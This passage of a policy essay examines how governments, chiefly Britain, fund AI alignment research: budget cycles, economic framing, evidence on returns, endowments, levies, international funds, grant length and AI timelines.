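However, setting budgets years in advance makes it hard for the EU to react. Governments settled the present framework in December 2020, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. The European Commission can change the topics of Horizon Europe's funding competitions through work programmes, which it revises every year or two, but the amounts for each broad area were largely fixed before most politicians had heard of alignment. AI safety research has therefore had to fit into categories written for other fields.

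Seven-year budgets can also be late, though European researchers face this uncertainty less often than Americans, who face it every autumn. The last negotiations ran until the end of 2020, so the Commission didn't adopt the first main work programme of Horizon Europe until June 2021, and some competitions opened months later than researchers had expected. The Commission has proposed €175 billion for research in the next seven-year framework, which should start in January 2028, but governments and the European Parliament still have to agree on it.

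## Economic justification and what it does to the research

A long budget only helps research that a treasury has agreed to pay for, and treasuries usually ask what the country will get in return. British ministers have mostly answered with economic-outcome framing, by promising growth, jobs, adoption or competitiveness. They make three claims for safety research:

- The trust claim is that the research makes people trust AI more, so they adopt it sooner and the economy grows.
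- The industry claim is that it leads to new companies and skilled jobs at home.
- The harm claim is that it prevents accidents, attacks or a loss of control that would cost far more than the research does.

All three could be true of the same project, but they point to different spending. A government that cared only about industry would fund British start-ups, while one that cared only about preventing harm would fund the best theorist it could find, even one who lived abroad and never sold anything.

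### Does distrust hold back adoption?

The trust claim needs evidence that research makes AI systems more reliable, that people notice the improvement, and that they then use AI more. A good test of the last step would raise trust in AI at some firms but not at others, then compare how many in each group bought AI tools.

Experiments on individuals give weaker evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with an AI system's help, and those who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its advice. This is a correlation, so trust may not have caused the difference. Participants who trusted the system less made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Careful users should check claims this way, but a government that only wanted faster adoption might see it as a problem.

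People also avoid AI for reasons that have little to do with trust. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with AI recommendations. The workers followed the recommendations less often, and performed worse, when their evaluator could see how much they relied on AI. They feared that heavy reliance would make them look unsure of their own judgement, a fear that better alignment would not remove.

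*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reviews earlier research and lists trust as one of several barriers, along with aversion to algorithms and the social consequences of using AI at work. The claim about trust looks stronger for high-stakes jobs. Judges and air traffic controllers, for example, have raised concerns about AI's effect on reliability and on their own responsibility. Research that made AI demonstrably reliable might persuade them to use it.

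Alignment research will not always reduce distrust of AI, even if that distrust is a large barrier to adoption. A proof that a popular safety method cannot work, for example, would give people a good reason to trust AI less. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of public perceptions, points out that people who trust AI too little may miss its benefits, while those who trust it too much may rely on it when they shouldn't. Good research should bring trust closer to what the systems deserve, which will sometimes slow adoption.

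### Companies and disasters

To support the industry claim, a government would have to count the companies and jobs that exist because of its grants. For the Alignment Project, it could compare the teams that won awards with the 41 that were shortlisted but received nothing. It is too early to know the result, but if the winners start many more companies over the next five years, that would be decent evidence. The winners may, however, have been stronger teams to begin with.

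Any companies that do appear may not be British, because the fund supports researchers in eight countries and lets them keep what they develop. By contrast, Innovate UK's *Sovereign AI* competition, which has an openly industrial aim, requires an organisation that applies alone to be a business registered in the UK.

Justifying the research by the harm it would prevent requires three numbers: the cost of the harm, its probability, and how much the research reduces that probability. Officials can estimate these for a common harm such as fraud, because there are records of past losses, but nobody can estimate them with much confidence for a catastrophe that has never happened.

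Suppose such a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion. A £27 million programme would pay for itself if it reduced the probability by 0.0027 percentage points, or about one chance in 37,000. That reduction seems small, but no one could measure it, so neither supporters of the programme nor sceptics who think it has no effect can back their view with measurements. The harm claim is probably the best economic reason to fund alignment theory, but it is the hardest to demonstrate.

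### What ministers promised

Four official announcements between March 2025 and October 2026 use all three claims, in different proportions.

| Announcement | Trust | Industry | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge Fund, March 2025 | Central: public confidence will raise adoption and growth | Brief: more AI "developed on UK shores" | Prominent: failures or misuse in finance, healthcare and energy |
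| Alignment Project launch, July 2025 | Central: trust is a barrier to adoption | Present: venture capital and skilled jobs | Prominent: risks to the public and loss of control |
| Alignment Project awards, February 2026 | Central: trust is a barrier to adoption | Slight: new jobs and British leadership in research | Brief: systems that people cannot anticipate or control |
| Treasury package, October 2026 | Present: confidence will help drive adoption | Central: British AI firms, chips and skills | Central: cyber, biological and other threats |

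The Challenge Fund was for security research, but in the headline of *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government promised to "ramp up public trust and adoption". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, called alignment and human oversight key open questions in technical AI safety. The government also said the fund would "drive long-term economic growth".

When it launched the Alignment Project that July, the UK government went further and claimed that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption - trust". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the fund would help make AI more capable of delivering growth, better public services and skilled jobs. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, warned that highly capable, misaligned systems could act in ways beyond human control, and did not mention growth. They were presumably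 addressing different audiences, since a theorist deciding whether to apply would care more about the control problem than about job creation.

By February 2026 the UK government's emphasis had shifted towards AI adoption. It linked alignment to higher productivity and faster medical scans, and gave the dangers of uncontrolled AI a single paragraph. Its list of the fund's benefits included academic mentoring but not venture capital, which had been on the July list. The backers had not necessarily dropped the commercial aim, since in August 2026 the AI Security Institute was still offering private investment for "commercial alignment solutions" on the fund's website.

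The October 2026 package put more weight on threats. HM Treasury argued that Britain would realise AI's economic opportunities only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled dangers. The Budget document, as quoted in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), also made these opportunities conditional on AI being "trusted and secure". After a summer of incidents, ministers could hardly present safety as mainly a matter of public confidence. But they still described the harm as an obstacle to growth, and did not estimate its cost.

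### From the press release to the score sheet

Ministers can talk about growth without changing which projects get funded. One can check whether funding decisions changed by comparing the ministers' announcements with the instructions that applicants and assessors received.

The Alignment Project's five assessment criteria do not include growth, jobs or adoption. In its application guidance, the UK AI Security Institute described the fund's purpose as making advanced AI safe, reliable and beneficial to society. A proposal could show its relevance by "filling gaps in existing knowledge", which a theorist can do without promising a product. In Canada, the political case for the fund also differed from the invitation to researchers. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked about his country's "economic future" in the British launch announcement, while CIFAR invited Canadian researchers to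 help keep advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial to society".

The requirement that proposals be "actionable" comes closest to the ministers' language. On the fund's website, the AI Security Institute expanded it to cover outputs that could contribute to real-world applications, policy recommendations or the development of safe AI. But a demand for usefulness need not come from the Treasury. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a private funder of research on cooperation involving AI, also includes impact and feasibility in its *Assessment Criteria* for choosing projects. However, it judges impact from society's point of view and apparently treats commercial value as a sign that someone else might do the work anyway.

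The Challenge Fund's announcement and funding call differed in the same way. The requirement in the press release was "clear, tangible security solutions", while the call on the UK AI Security Institute's website had the looser requirement of "clear pathways to impact" and did not mention growth. According to Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* notice, alignment was one of four priority areas, along with safeguards, control and societal resilience.

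Payment terms may influence the research more than the speeches do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) would normally pay only at the end of a project, after approving a final report, according to its *AISI Challenge Fund* notice on the government's grants website. On its own website, however, the institute promised monthly payments in arrears, tied to milestones, and expected recipients to report progress against financial and other performance measures. The Alignment Project has a similar system, and its staff check at the end whether a team has met "all agreed outcomes".

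A theorist can work within these rules by promising a paper on whether a weak judge can check a stronger system, rather than a proof that it can. But she cannot easily drop the question in month three for a better one, as an AISI employee could. The rules exist mainly to account for public money, and AISI might have used them even if no minister had mentioned economic growth.

Some funders consider the national interest when choosing projects. When ARIA's programme directors recommend projects, they consider "benefit to the UK" along with the balance of the whole programme. The UK-benefit criterion could favour a project that would create British companies, but protecting Britain from a disaster would also count as a benefit.

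### How priorities enter American grants

The best evidence on how political priorities enter grant calls comes from the United States. For *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) collected 40,514 funding notices that civilian federal agencies published between 2009 and 2024. They searched the notices for terms such as "machine learning", read the matches, and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged grant-holders to use it.

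Only nine of the 407 notices included criteria or restrictions specific to AI. The agencies usually promoted AI in their programme descriptions. In 109 cases they suggested it as a tool for another purpose. For example, the housing department proposed using machine learning to identify tenants at risk of eviction. Several notices for AI education cited a 2019 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to prioritise the subject.

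A priority stated in the programme description rather than the scoring criteria can still affect who wins. In one NIST competition for laser maps of buildings, assessors awarded points partly for how well applicants understood the programme's goals. Those goals appeared elsewhere in the notice, so an applicant who read only the scoring criteria would have missed part of what the assessors wanted.

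Funders occasionally make a political priority an explicit criterion for a grant. In 2024 the health department asked applicants for one grant to show that they knew the principles of safe and responsible AI in President Biden's executive order. Trump rescinded the order in early 2025.

Bateyko and Levy's collection does not include NSF or NIH, which probably advertise their grants elsewhere, so basic research is under-represented. They also studied what the notices asked for rather than which projects won. Their findings still suggest checking the stated objectives of British funds. If the Alignment Project's guidance had listed growth as an objective, assessors could have rewarded it under "relevance" without a separate criterion. The guidance didn't list it, so the ministers' language probably had little direct effect on the scores.

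Economic priorities may matter more before a call opens, when officials decide which programmes should exist. In October 2026, HM Treasury put an extra £60 million into a scheme that buys new technology for health and care and for "AI security, assurance and safe adoption". This gave companies selling model-testing tools a possible customer, while theorists gained only the chance of a share of AISI's new money. If most of the money goes to programmes that theorists can't apply to, theoretical work can lose out even when assessors don't mark it down.

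### What public research returns

Governments that want to justify research by economic growth have good evidence that research in general produces it. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examines what happened to American productivity after Congress changed the research budgets of five large agencies, including NASA, NIH and NSF.

Simply comparing research spending with growth would be misleading, because Congress might spend more on research in response to the economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore identified 257 large changes in appropriations between 1947 and 2019 and read speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each one. They excluded 46 that responded to short-term economic conditions, such as the extra money for NIH in the 2009 stimulus. They kept changes with other motives, including the response to Sputnik and Nixon's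 "war on cancer". They estimated how productivity developed over the 15 years after each change, allowing for earlier trends in productivity, research and share prices.

*The Returns to Government R&D*, by Fieldhouse and Mertens, found that defence research had no clear long-term effect on business productivity, but civilian research had a large one. An increase in civilian appropriations that raised the government's total stock of research by 1% eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2%. The version revised in December 2025 put the average return on civilian research at 140% to 210%, down from 150% to 300% in the first version.

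The stock of civilian government research averaged 3.9% of GDP, so increasing it by 1% costs about 0.039% of GDP. The increase raises output by about 0.06%, according to Fieldhouse and Mertens' estimate of the direct effect. Each extra dollar in the stock therefore adds roughly $1.50 to output every year.

Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* explains that such broad estimates are useful because the returns from one successful programme may not be typical of public research as a whole. But an average over all civilian research may not apply to alignment. NASA received the largest share of the extra money, and excluding NASA left the estimated effect similar in size but much less certain. At most 32 cents of each extra dollar went to basic research, so the estimate does not measure the return on basic research alone.

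The benefits also took a long time to arrive. The table applies the American delays to money a British chancellor provided in October 2026.

| Effect | Delay in the United States | Equivalent date |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending peaks | About 6 years | 2032 |
| More people work in research | 3 to 8 years | 2029 to 2034 |
| More people receive science and engineering doctorates | 7 or 8 years onwards | From 2033 or 2034 |
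| Firms receive more valuable patents | 7 to 13 years | 2033 to 2039 |
| Business productivity is clearly higher | 8 to 15 years | 2034 to 2041 |

Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029 and will probably hold another before the productivity gains become clear. An American president who increased research spending on the first day in office would have left by then, even after serving two full terms. AI may shorten these delays if it speeds up research, but estimates of their length come almost entirely from a period before it could do so.

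Fieldhouse and Mertens describe research as "unlikely to produce significant macroeconomic effects within the electoral cycle", and suggest this is one reason Congress seldom uses it to manage the economy. Most of the large increases in research funding came from politicians who wanted to reach the moon, cure a disease or catch up with a rival, and the economic growth was largely a by-product. A government can therefore get an economic return from research it did not choose for its economic promise.

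### Disasters that never happen

Measuring the return in productivity also leaves out much of what alignment research is for. Productivity statistics compare what an economy produces with the labour and capital it uses. If a theorem prevents an AI system from shutting down the power grid, factories produce what they would have on a normal day, and the statistics show no gain.

Suppose research reduces the annual probability of a £50 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is £500 million a year, which would justify a large programme. But the chance of getting through ten years without the disaster only rises from 82% to 90%. Even without the research, the disaster would probably not have happened in that decade, so an economist reviewing the figures afterwards could reasonably conclude that the research had achieved nothing.

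Productivity estimates can also miss the benefits of defence research. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting productivity gain from it, and suggest that military secrecy may limit how far its results spread. But Congress funded ballistic missiles for defence, and if they deterred a war, the estimates would leave out that enormous benefit.

Capability spillover makes the measure even more misleading. Suppose one project finds a training method that makes models a little safer and much more capable, while another proves that a common safety method will fail. A treasury that judged research by growth would prefer the first, because it could raise productivity within a few years. The spillover would appear as a benefit in the productivity figures, although it may harm safety.

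### The case for talking about growth

Economic framing has probably helped AISI get money. Civil Service World reported that AISI's £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review came under the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for getting economic benefits from AI. This was 12% of the plan's money. The contents page of DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report lists safe and trusted AI under the heading "Lay the foundations to enable AI". A separate request for alignment research probably would not have done as well in a spending round that favoured growth.

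The October 2026 Budget also fits this explanation. techUK values the whole AI package at more than £700 million, with nearly three-fifths for AI security, but the year's incidents may explain the security funding better than any economic argument does. When techUK welcomed the money for AISI, it praised the institute's technical expertise and international influence rather than its contribution to growth.

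The economic framing also makes it easier to hold ministers to account. If a minister promises that research will increase adoption, Parliament can later ask whether it did, which it could not do with a vague promise to protect humanity. So far, though, ministers have not said how much adoption or growth they expect from alignment research, so they have accepted little of this accountability.

It is easier to produce figures for other kinds of AI spending than for basic safety research. In the October announcement, HM Treasury reported that AI had led to an 11.5% rise in the number of suspected lung cancer cases identified within 24 hours. A year of theoretical work yields no comparable figure. An official who has to defend both programmes at the next spending review will find the hospital software much easier to justify, and may shift money towards safety projects that produce similar numbers,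 such as model testing. The criteria for AISI's grants show only mild pressure in this direction, and the Alignment Project funded a good deal of theory.

### When growth seems to need less caution

The greater risk is that governments will use the economic argument against safety research. In 2025 President Trump replaced Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI with one that, as Bateyko and Levy describe it, aimed to reduce regulatory barriers to innovation. Both administrations wanted the United States to benefit from AI. A finance minister who believes caution is delaying new products can cite the same goal to argue for less safety work. Ministers who have presented safety mainly as a route to growth will then find it harder to object.

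Inconvenient results are a problem even when ministers remain enthusiastic. If AISI paid for a study that found a widely used AI system to be unreliable, the study would be a success under the harm claim but a failure under the trust claim. Nothing suggests that AISI has suppressed such a result, and it has warned the prime minister that current safety techniques have significant limitations. But an institute whose budget depended on public confidence in AI would have a reason to be less candid.

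Adoption could also rise without help from alignment research. If nine in ten British firms used advanced AI by 2030 despite little progress on alignment, distrust would not be stopping them, and the trust claim would no longer justify the research. But a serious failure would do more damage than before, because so many firms would depend on the same few systems. A minister who had defended the research only as a way to increase adoption would have lost that argument when the country most needed the results.

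## Ways to protect long research from short timetables

A government that promises ten years of research funding leaves most of the payments to its successors. It cannot bind them completely, because a later Parliament or Congress can repeal earlier laws, but it can make withdrawing the money slower and more embarrassing. Some of the usual remedies protect the level of funding, some make it less volatile, and some limit ministers' power over how it is divided.

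### Paying at the start and keeping what is left

Paying each grant in full when it is awarded makes funding more stable for researchers who already hold grants. In the earlier example of a halved budget, this let all 50 existing projects finish, while yearly payments stopped 25 of them. It doesn't protect future budgets, and ministers can still choose different subjects for the next round.

NIH switched some of its grants to full upfront funding in 2025. Under this method, the agency usually sets all the money aside at the start and American universities draw it down as they spend, so a grant can still be cancelled partway through. NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants that year, including many it had already funded in full, and some researchers had to go to court to get theirs back.

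Britain's plan for longer funding has a similar exit clause. The UK government's *Awarding ten-year R&D funding* (2025) lets departments promise selected organisations a minimum sum for about ten years, well beyond the current spending review. Every agreement must also let the government end the funding when the recipient is not at fault, recover unspent money and stop at agreed break points. Officials must word their announcements so that nobody expects the full ten years. Because stopping the money takes a deliberate decision, this probably protects a laboratory from routine budget cuts, but not from a minister who wants it closed.

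The selection criteria could also affect which kinds of research get funded. Two of the four refer to economic growth, including the one on attracting talent, which specifies skills critical to "the UK growth agenda". An institute for alignment theory would qualify more easily through international collaboration.

Money that does not expire at the end of the financial year reduces the rush to spend in the last few weeks, which is another source of volatility. It can also improve the mix of projects, because officials no longer have a reason to prefer those that finish by then. Congress gives the Department of Energy's Office of Science, the main American funder of physics facilities, money that remains available until the office spends it.

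Non-expiring money also protects against a pocket rescission, because it cannot lapse while Congress considers the president's request. But without a deadline that forces an agency to spend the money, a hostile administration could delay for years. A large unspent balance is also an easy target for cuts. In July 2025 Congress cancelled the money left in many of the climate programmes it had created three years earlier.

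British departments have less room to do this because Parliament authorises their spending one year at a time, as HM Treasury's *New guidance on Novel, Contentious or Repercussive spending* (2026) restates. They need the Treasury's agreement to carry money forward, and the next chancellor can refuse it.

### What an endowment costs

An endowment is capital that a research organisation invests and draws on to pay for its work. It protects the level and steadiness of funding because the organisation no longer needs a new government decision each year.

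Suppose the organisation spends *R* at the end of each year and its investments earn a real return (a return after inflation) of *r*. To pay for *n* years of research it needs

*R* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)) / *r*.

Paying out £10 million a year for ten years, with a 4% return, takes about £81 million up front. Investment returns supply the other £19 million. To pay out the same amount for ever, the organisation must spend only the return, so the formula becomes *R* / *r*, which gives £250 million.

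| Real return | £10 million a year for ten years | £10 million a year for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £90 million | £500 million |
| 3% | £85 million | £333 million |
| 4% | £81 million | £250 million |
| 5% | £77 million | £200 million |

A permanent endowment is much more sensitive to the return than a ten-year fund. If the organisation receives £250 million, expects 4% and earns 3%, it will run out of money after about 47 years. A ten-year fund that also earns 3% instead of 4% pays nine years in full and falls about £6 million short in the tenth.

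More than two-thirds of the £250 million pays for research after the tenth year. The £250 million is also slightly more than AISI's whole four-year settlement of £240 million in 2025. It is only about 0.4% of the department's research budget over the same four years, which DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* (2025) puts at £58.5 billion. But the Treasury would have to find it all at once, for work that costs £10 million in the first year. The reason to pay for an endowment is stable funding. If the government borrows the money, the arrangement saves money only if the investments earn more than the interest on the debt.

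Britain has tried endowing research on a small scale. The Government Actuary's Department's *Securing the future* (2025) describes a pilot, the Research Ventures Catalyst, in which DSIT endowed one new research organisation with more than £12 million. Government research funding had not typically used endowments before, and the approvals process was "intricate". At a 4% return, £12 million would provide only £480,000 a year indefinitely, so the organisation presumably plans to spend the capital. It may be Bind Research, a finalist for which DSIT's *Research Ventures Catalyst* (2025) lists £12.9 million. The scheme also drew in private money. Another finalist, PharosAI, which develops AI for cancer care, had £24.7 million from non-public sources alongside £18.9 million from DSIT.

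A later government would find it hard to take back an endowment that an independent charity already holds, but it could more easily cut the charity's other grants by the same amount. A determined government might still try to reclaim money already paid out. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency cancelled $20 billion of climate grants whose recipients already had the money in accounts at Citibank. The bank froze the accounts and the recipients sued.

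### Distance from ministers

An arm's-length body spends public money without ministers choosing the projects, which mainly protects the mix of research. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, runs the Faraday Discovery Fellowships with a fund from DSIT. A minister who disliked a fellow's subject would have to overrule the academy in public. The first seven fellows were chosen from more than 600 initial applications, and each can receive up to £8 million over ten years (Royal Society, 2025). Their subjects range from extreme weather to gene expression in plants.

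The government can reduce this distance without closing anything. UKRI is also at arm's length, but in December 2025 it replaced separate settlements for its research councils with four "buckets", one of them for government and societal priorities. Curiosity-driven research kept a broadly flat budget, while AI research was due to rise to almost £400 million a year by 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025). DSIT had already said that UKRI's new chief executive would ensure it could deliver "in line with the government's R&D priorities". Ministers influenced the balance between fields without choosing individual projects, though some of the extra AI money may reach alignment researchers. They can also appoint new leaders or attach conditions to the next budget, as Peter Kyle threatened to do at the Alan Turing Institute.

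Parliament can protect such a body from closure by law. The Act that created ARIA prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years, but they could still cut its budget. That budget is expected to reach £400 million a year by 2029-30, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI's annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade*.

### Putting the sum into law

A law can also protect the level of funding by specifying an amount. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 set aside $4.8 billion for NIH over ten years and fixed how much each programme could have each year. One of the programmes was the BRAIN Initiative, which develops tools for studying the brain. Congress still had to release each instalment, but it could do so outside its normal spending limits.

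Under the schedule, the BRAIN Initiative received $450 million in 2023 and $172 million in 2024. Congress did not raise the ordinary budget to make up the difference, so the programme's total fell by about 40%. This cut required no political opposition to brain research, because the drop was written into the same law that had protected the money for several years. H.R. 9363, the bill on US CAISI, would give less protection, because it authorises money without providing any.

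A government can miss a spending target even when it is written into law. A 2015 Act set Britain a target of spending 0.7% of national income on overseas aid. In 2021 ministers reduced aid to 0.5% without repealing the Act, since the only penalty for missing the target was having to explain themselves to Parliament. The cut left UKRI £120 million short of what it had already promised to aid-funded research projects, and UKRI reduced or ended some of them. A law requiring Britain to spend £10 million a year on alignment would need a stronger penalty, and a later Parliament could still repeal it.

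### Levies on AI companies

A levy takes money from an industry for a stated purpose. It can increase research funding without competing with hospitals and schools for general tax funds, and it brings in money each year as long as the industry has revenue.

Since April 2025, gambling companies in Great Britain have paid a compulsory levy to fund work on gambling harm. It raised just under £120 million in its first year, of which 20% goes to research, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026). UKRI runs the research programme, with an average of £20 million a year from 2025 to 2030. The plan for the levy survived a change of government, as the Conservatives consulted on it in late 2023 and Labour introduced it, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*.

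American politicians have proposed several taxes on AI companies, but mostly to help workers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would tax either the tokens (small units of text or other data) that AI models process or the revenue from AI services, whichever yields more. The rates would start at 2% and 3% and rise with unemployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models. If Britain charged 3% and gave a fifth of the proceeds to alignment research, about £1.7 billion of revenue could provide £10 million a year.

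Some academics have wider aims. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to study point-of-sale surcharges on the use of AI models, mainly to protect government revenue as automation spreads. TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025) summarises an argument by two University of Alabama law professors for using tax policy to increase investment in safety.

A levy needs a clear definition of who pays. The Gambling Commission already licenses every operator that pays the gambling levy, but no similar register exists for businesses that use AI. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that Senator Mark Kelly's plan for an industry contribution did not specify the amount or whether it would count as a tax.

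Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a fund that falls between a levy and an endowment. It would collect a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid in shares. The *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* sets an annual payout of 5% of the fund's value, for payments to the public and services such as health care. The commissioners who would run the fund have public safety among their goals, so they might support safety research, but the summary reserves no money for it. If the shares earned a real return of 4%, a 5% payout would slowly reduce the fund's real value.

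A later government can undo a levy quite easily. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* explains that the gambling levy rests on secondary legislation. Ministers can change such legislation with much less debate than an Act requires. The industry may also turn against a levy. In 2021 British growers of potatoes and of fruit and vegetables voted to end the levies that paid for research on their crops, and ministers abolished them. Less visibly, the Treasury can keep a levy and cut its own research spending by the same amount.

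Critics also worry that companies will expect something in return for their money. The gambling levy was partly meant to prevent this, because operators had previously funded research and treatment organisations directly. But some researchers still objected when UKRI invited industry partners into its gambling research. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* reports that UKRI clarified its definition of industry, but one critic still thought organisations with gambling money could steer the research.

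The objection is stronger against gifts than against levies, because a company that must pay cannot threaten to withdraw its funding, whereas the Alignment Project's corporate donors can decline to contribute to another round. But a levy on revenue gives researchers a stake in the industry's growth. If regulators delay an unsafe model and AI companies' revenue falls, the budget for alignment research falls too. A government could avoid that by fixing the total in advance and dividing it among the companies by size.

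### International funds

A joint fund can justify more spending than any member would choose alone. In the earlier example, Britain paid a £0.6 million subsidy and received only about £150,000 of the £4.6 million benefit to people outside the firm. A group of countries producing half the world's output would receive about £2.3 million, nearly four times the subsidy.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has been funded under a treaty since 1954. Its members pay in proportion to national income, so its budget does not depend on one country's election. Members can still leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983.

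Physicists have a strong reason to lobby for their country's membership in CERN, because if it leaves they may lose access to a machine that no single country could afford. An international alignment fund would lack this advantage, since alignment theorists need no accelerator and their published proofs are free to everyone. The fund could create a similar incentive by giving members' researchers shared computing time or access to advanced models, though this would somewhat reduce the openness that justifies public money.

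Political disputes can also interrupt payments to researchers who have already won grants. A disagreement after Brexit kept Britain out of Horizon Europe until January 2024, and the British government had to guarantee awards that its researchers could not collect from Brussels. DSIT was still budgeting for the guarantee in 2025-26.

### Does longer funding produce better research?

The best-known evidence that secure funding improves a laboratory's work, rather than just keeping it open, comes from biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity with a large endowment, with scientists on ordinary NIH grants. HHMI appointed its investigators for five years at a time, let them change direction and usually forgave a disappointing first term. NIH grants typically ran for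 three to five years, supported a specific project and were hard to renew after a failure.

Because HHMI chooses people who are already successful, the three economists compared 73 HHMI investigators from the mid-1990s with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes rather than with average NIH scientists, and adjusted for differences in their previous records. They estimated that HHMI's support led to 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. It also led to 35% more flops, papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least successful earlier work. One would expect more hits and more flops if the scientists were taking bigger risks. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

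HHMI may still have recognised promise that past prizes and publications do not capture. The science blog Nintil calls the effect perhaps too good to be true, and points out that Azoulay was unsure how far the model could scale. HHMI's awards were larger than NIH's as well as longer and less restrictive, so the study cannot show which of these differences mattered.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate these features by asking professors across American universities how they would respond to a hypothetical grant whose size and length varied at random. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Realistic changes of 15% to 30% in a grant's size or length altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year.

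The professors were answering about hypothetical grants, and had little experience of long ones because few real grants last more than six years. But the result matters for alignment, where many researchers are young or work at non-profits and have no tenure. A ten-year fund that employs them on two-year contracts may not make them any bolder.

There is better support for the modest claim that longer funding keeps people in research. Tham's study of funding gaps found that even short interruptions drove some researchers out. The US National Cancer Institute gave some new investigators two years of funding beyond the usual five. *From improvised to intentional*, an article on the careers of doctors who do research, reports that the change led to nearly 40% more of them winning a second major grant, although the institute may have chosen stronger candidates for the longer award.

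Citations are a tolerable measure of influence in biomedicine, but they are less reliable in alignment, where a paper might attract thousands because it makes chatbots faster. HHMI also had long publication records to judge people by. A funder that copied its model in alignment would have to choose researchers with much shorter records, and should expect more of those choices to turn out badly.

### The case for letting governments change their minds

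Elected governments should be able to change course when voters dislike how public money is spent. A fund that politicians cannot control may serve the researchers who run it better than the public. Rules that prevent a minister from carelessly cutting alignment theory would also make it harder to end a bad programme.

However, most of the remedies leave that choice in place and only change its timing. Paying for grants in full still lets a new government stop all future awards on its first day, and a ten-year fund eventually expires. Ministers can also limit how much of a budget they protect. The British guidance tells departments to cap the share that goes to ten-year funding. It gives 10% as an example, but *Ten-year R&D budgets*, by the science campaign group CaSE, notes that it does not say how high the cap should be. The science minister, Lord Vallance, promised to keep shorter cycles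 for "emerging priorities" in the UK government's announcement of the scheme, *Government to set new ten-year budgets for R&D funding*. A permanent endowment is harder to defend on these grounds, because it commits voters who are not yet born.

Protected funding can also keep researchers working on an outdated agenda. A ten-year AI safety programme that began in 2016 might have spent its first half on game-playing systems and already committed its remaining money when ChatGPT appeared. This risk comes mostly from fixing the research subject, and funders can guarantee long-term funding without doing that. HHMI's investigators could change subject during an appointment, and ARIA moved £18 million within one programme when AI progress made the original plan outdated.

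Reviews help too. The Medical Research Council will fund its new centres for 14 years with a renewal point midway, according to Times Higher Education's *Ten-year budgets can boost national R&D aims*. A review also lets the funder adjust for inflation. It brings back some of the insecurity that long funding was meant to remove, but one serious review in seven years is much easier to cope with than a renewal every year. The reviewers should be able to continue funding a laboratory that has abandoned its first idea in good faith.

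### If powerful AI arrives first

Some people think ten-year programmes are pointless because AI is advancing too fast. If AI systems can do alignment research better than people by 2029, a grant that runs from 2027 to 2036 will spend most of those years paying for work that machines do more quickly. If those systems are dangerous, the later results will also come too late to help. On this view, a government should spend everything now.

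Forecasts of powerful AI differ by decades. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, expected the first general AI system in October 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects such AI in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047, if it arrives this century at all.

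Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much more demanding than automating AI research. Clark and OpenAI also have a stake in the technology they are predicting. But the institute says recent results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so a government should take the early dates seriously without relying on them.

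None of these is a forecast of when alignment research will stop being useful. Even if AI systems write the proofs, people will still have to decide what to prove and whether to trust the answer. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 and finishes in 2031 would graduate after Clark's dates, a year before Metaculus's and well before the institute's. She could produce useful results before she graduates.

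To compare the choices using the endowment formula, suppose a government sets aside £81 million at the start of 2027 and earns a 4% real return on the unspent money.

| Plan | Spent by the end of 2029 | Spent by the end of 2036 | Yearly spending after 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year sprint at £29 million a year | £88 million | £88 million | Nothing |
| Ten-year fund at £10 million a year | £30 million | £100 million | Nothing |
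| Permanent endowment at £3.2 million a year | £10 million | £32 million | £3.2 million |

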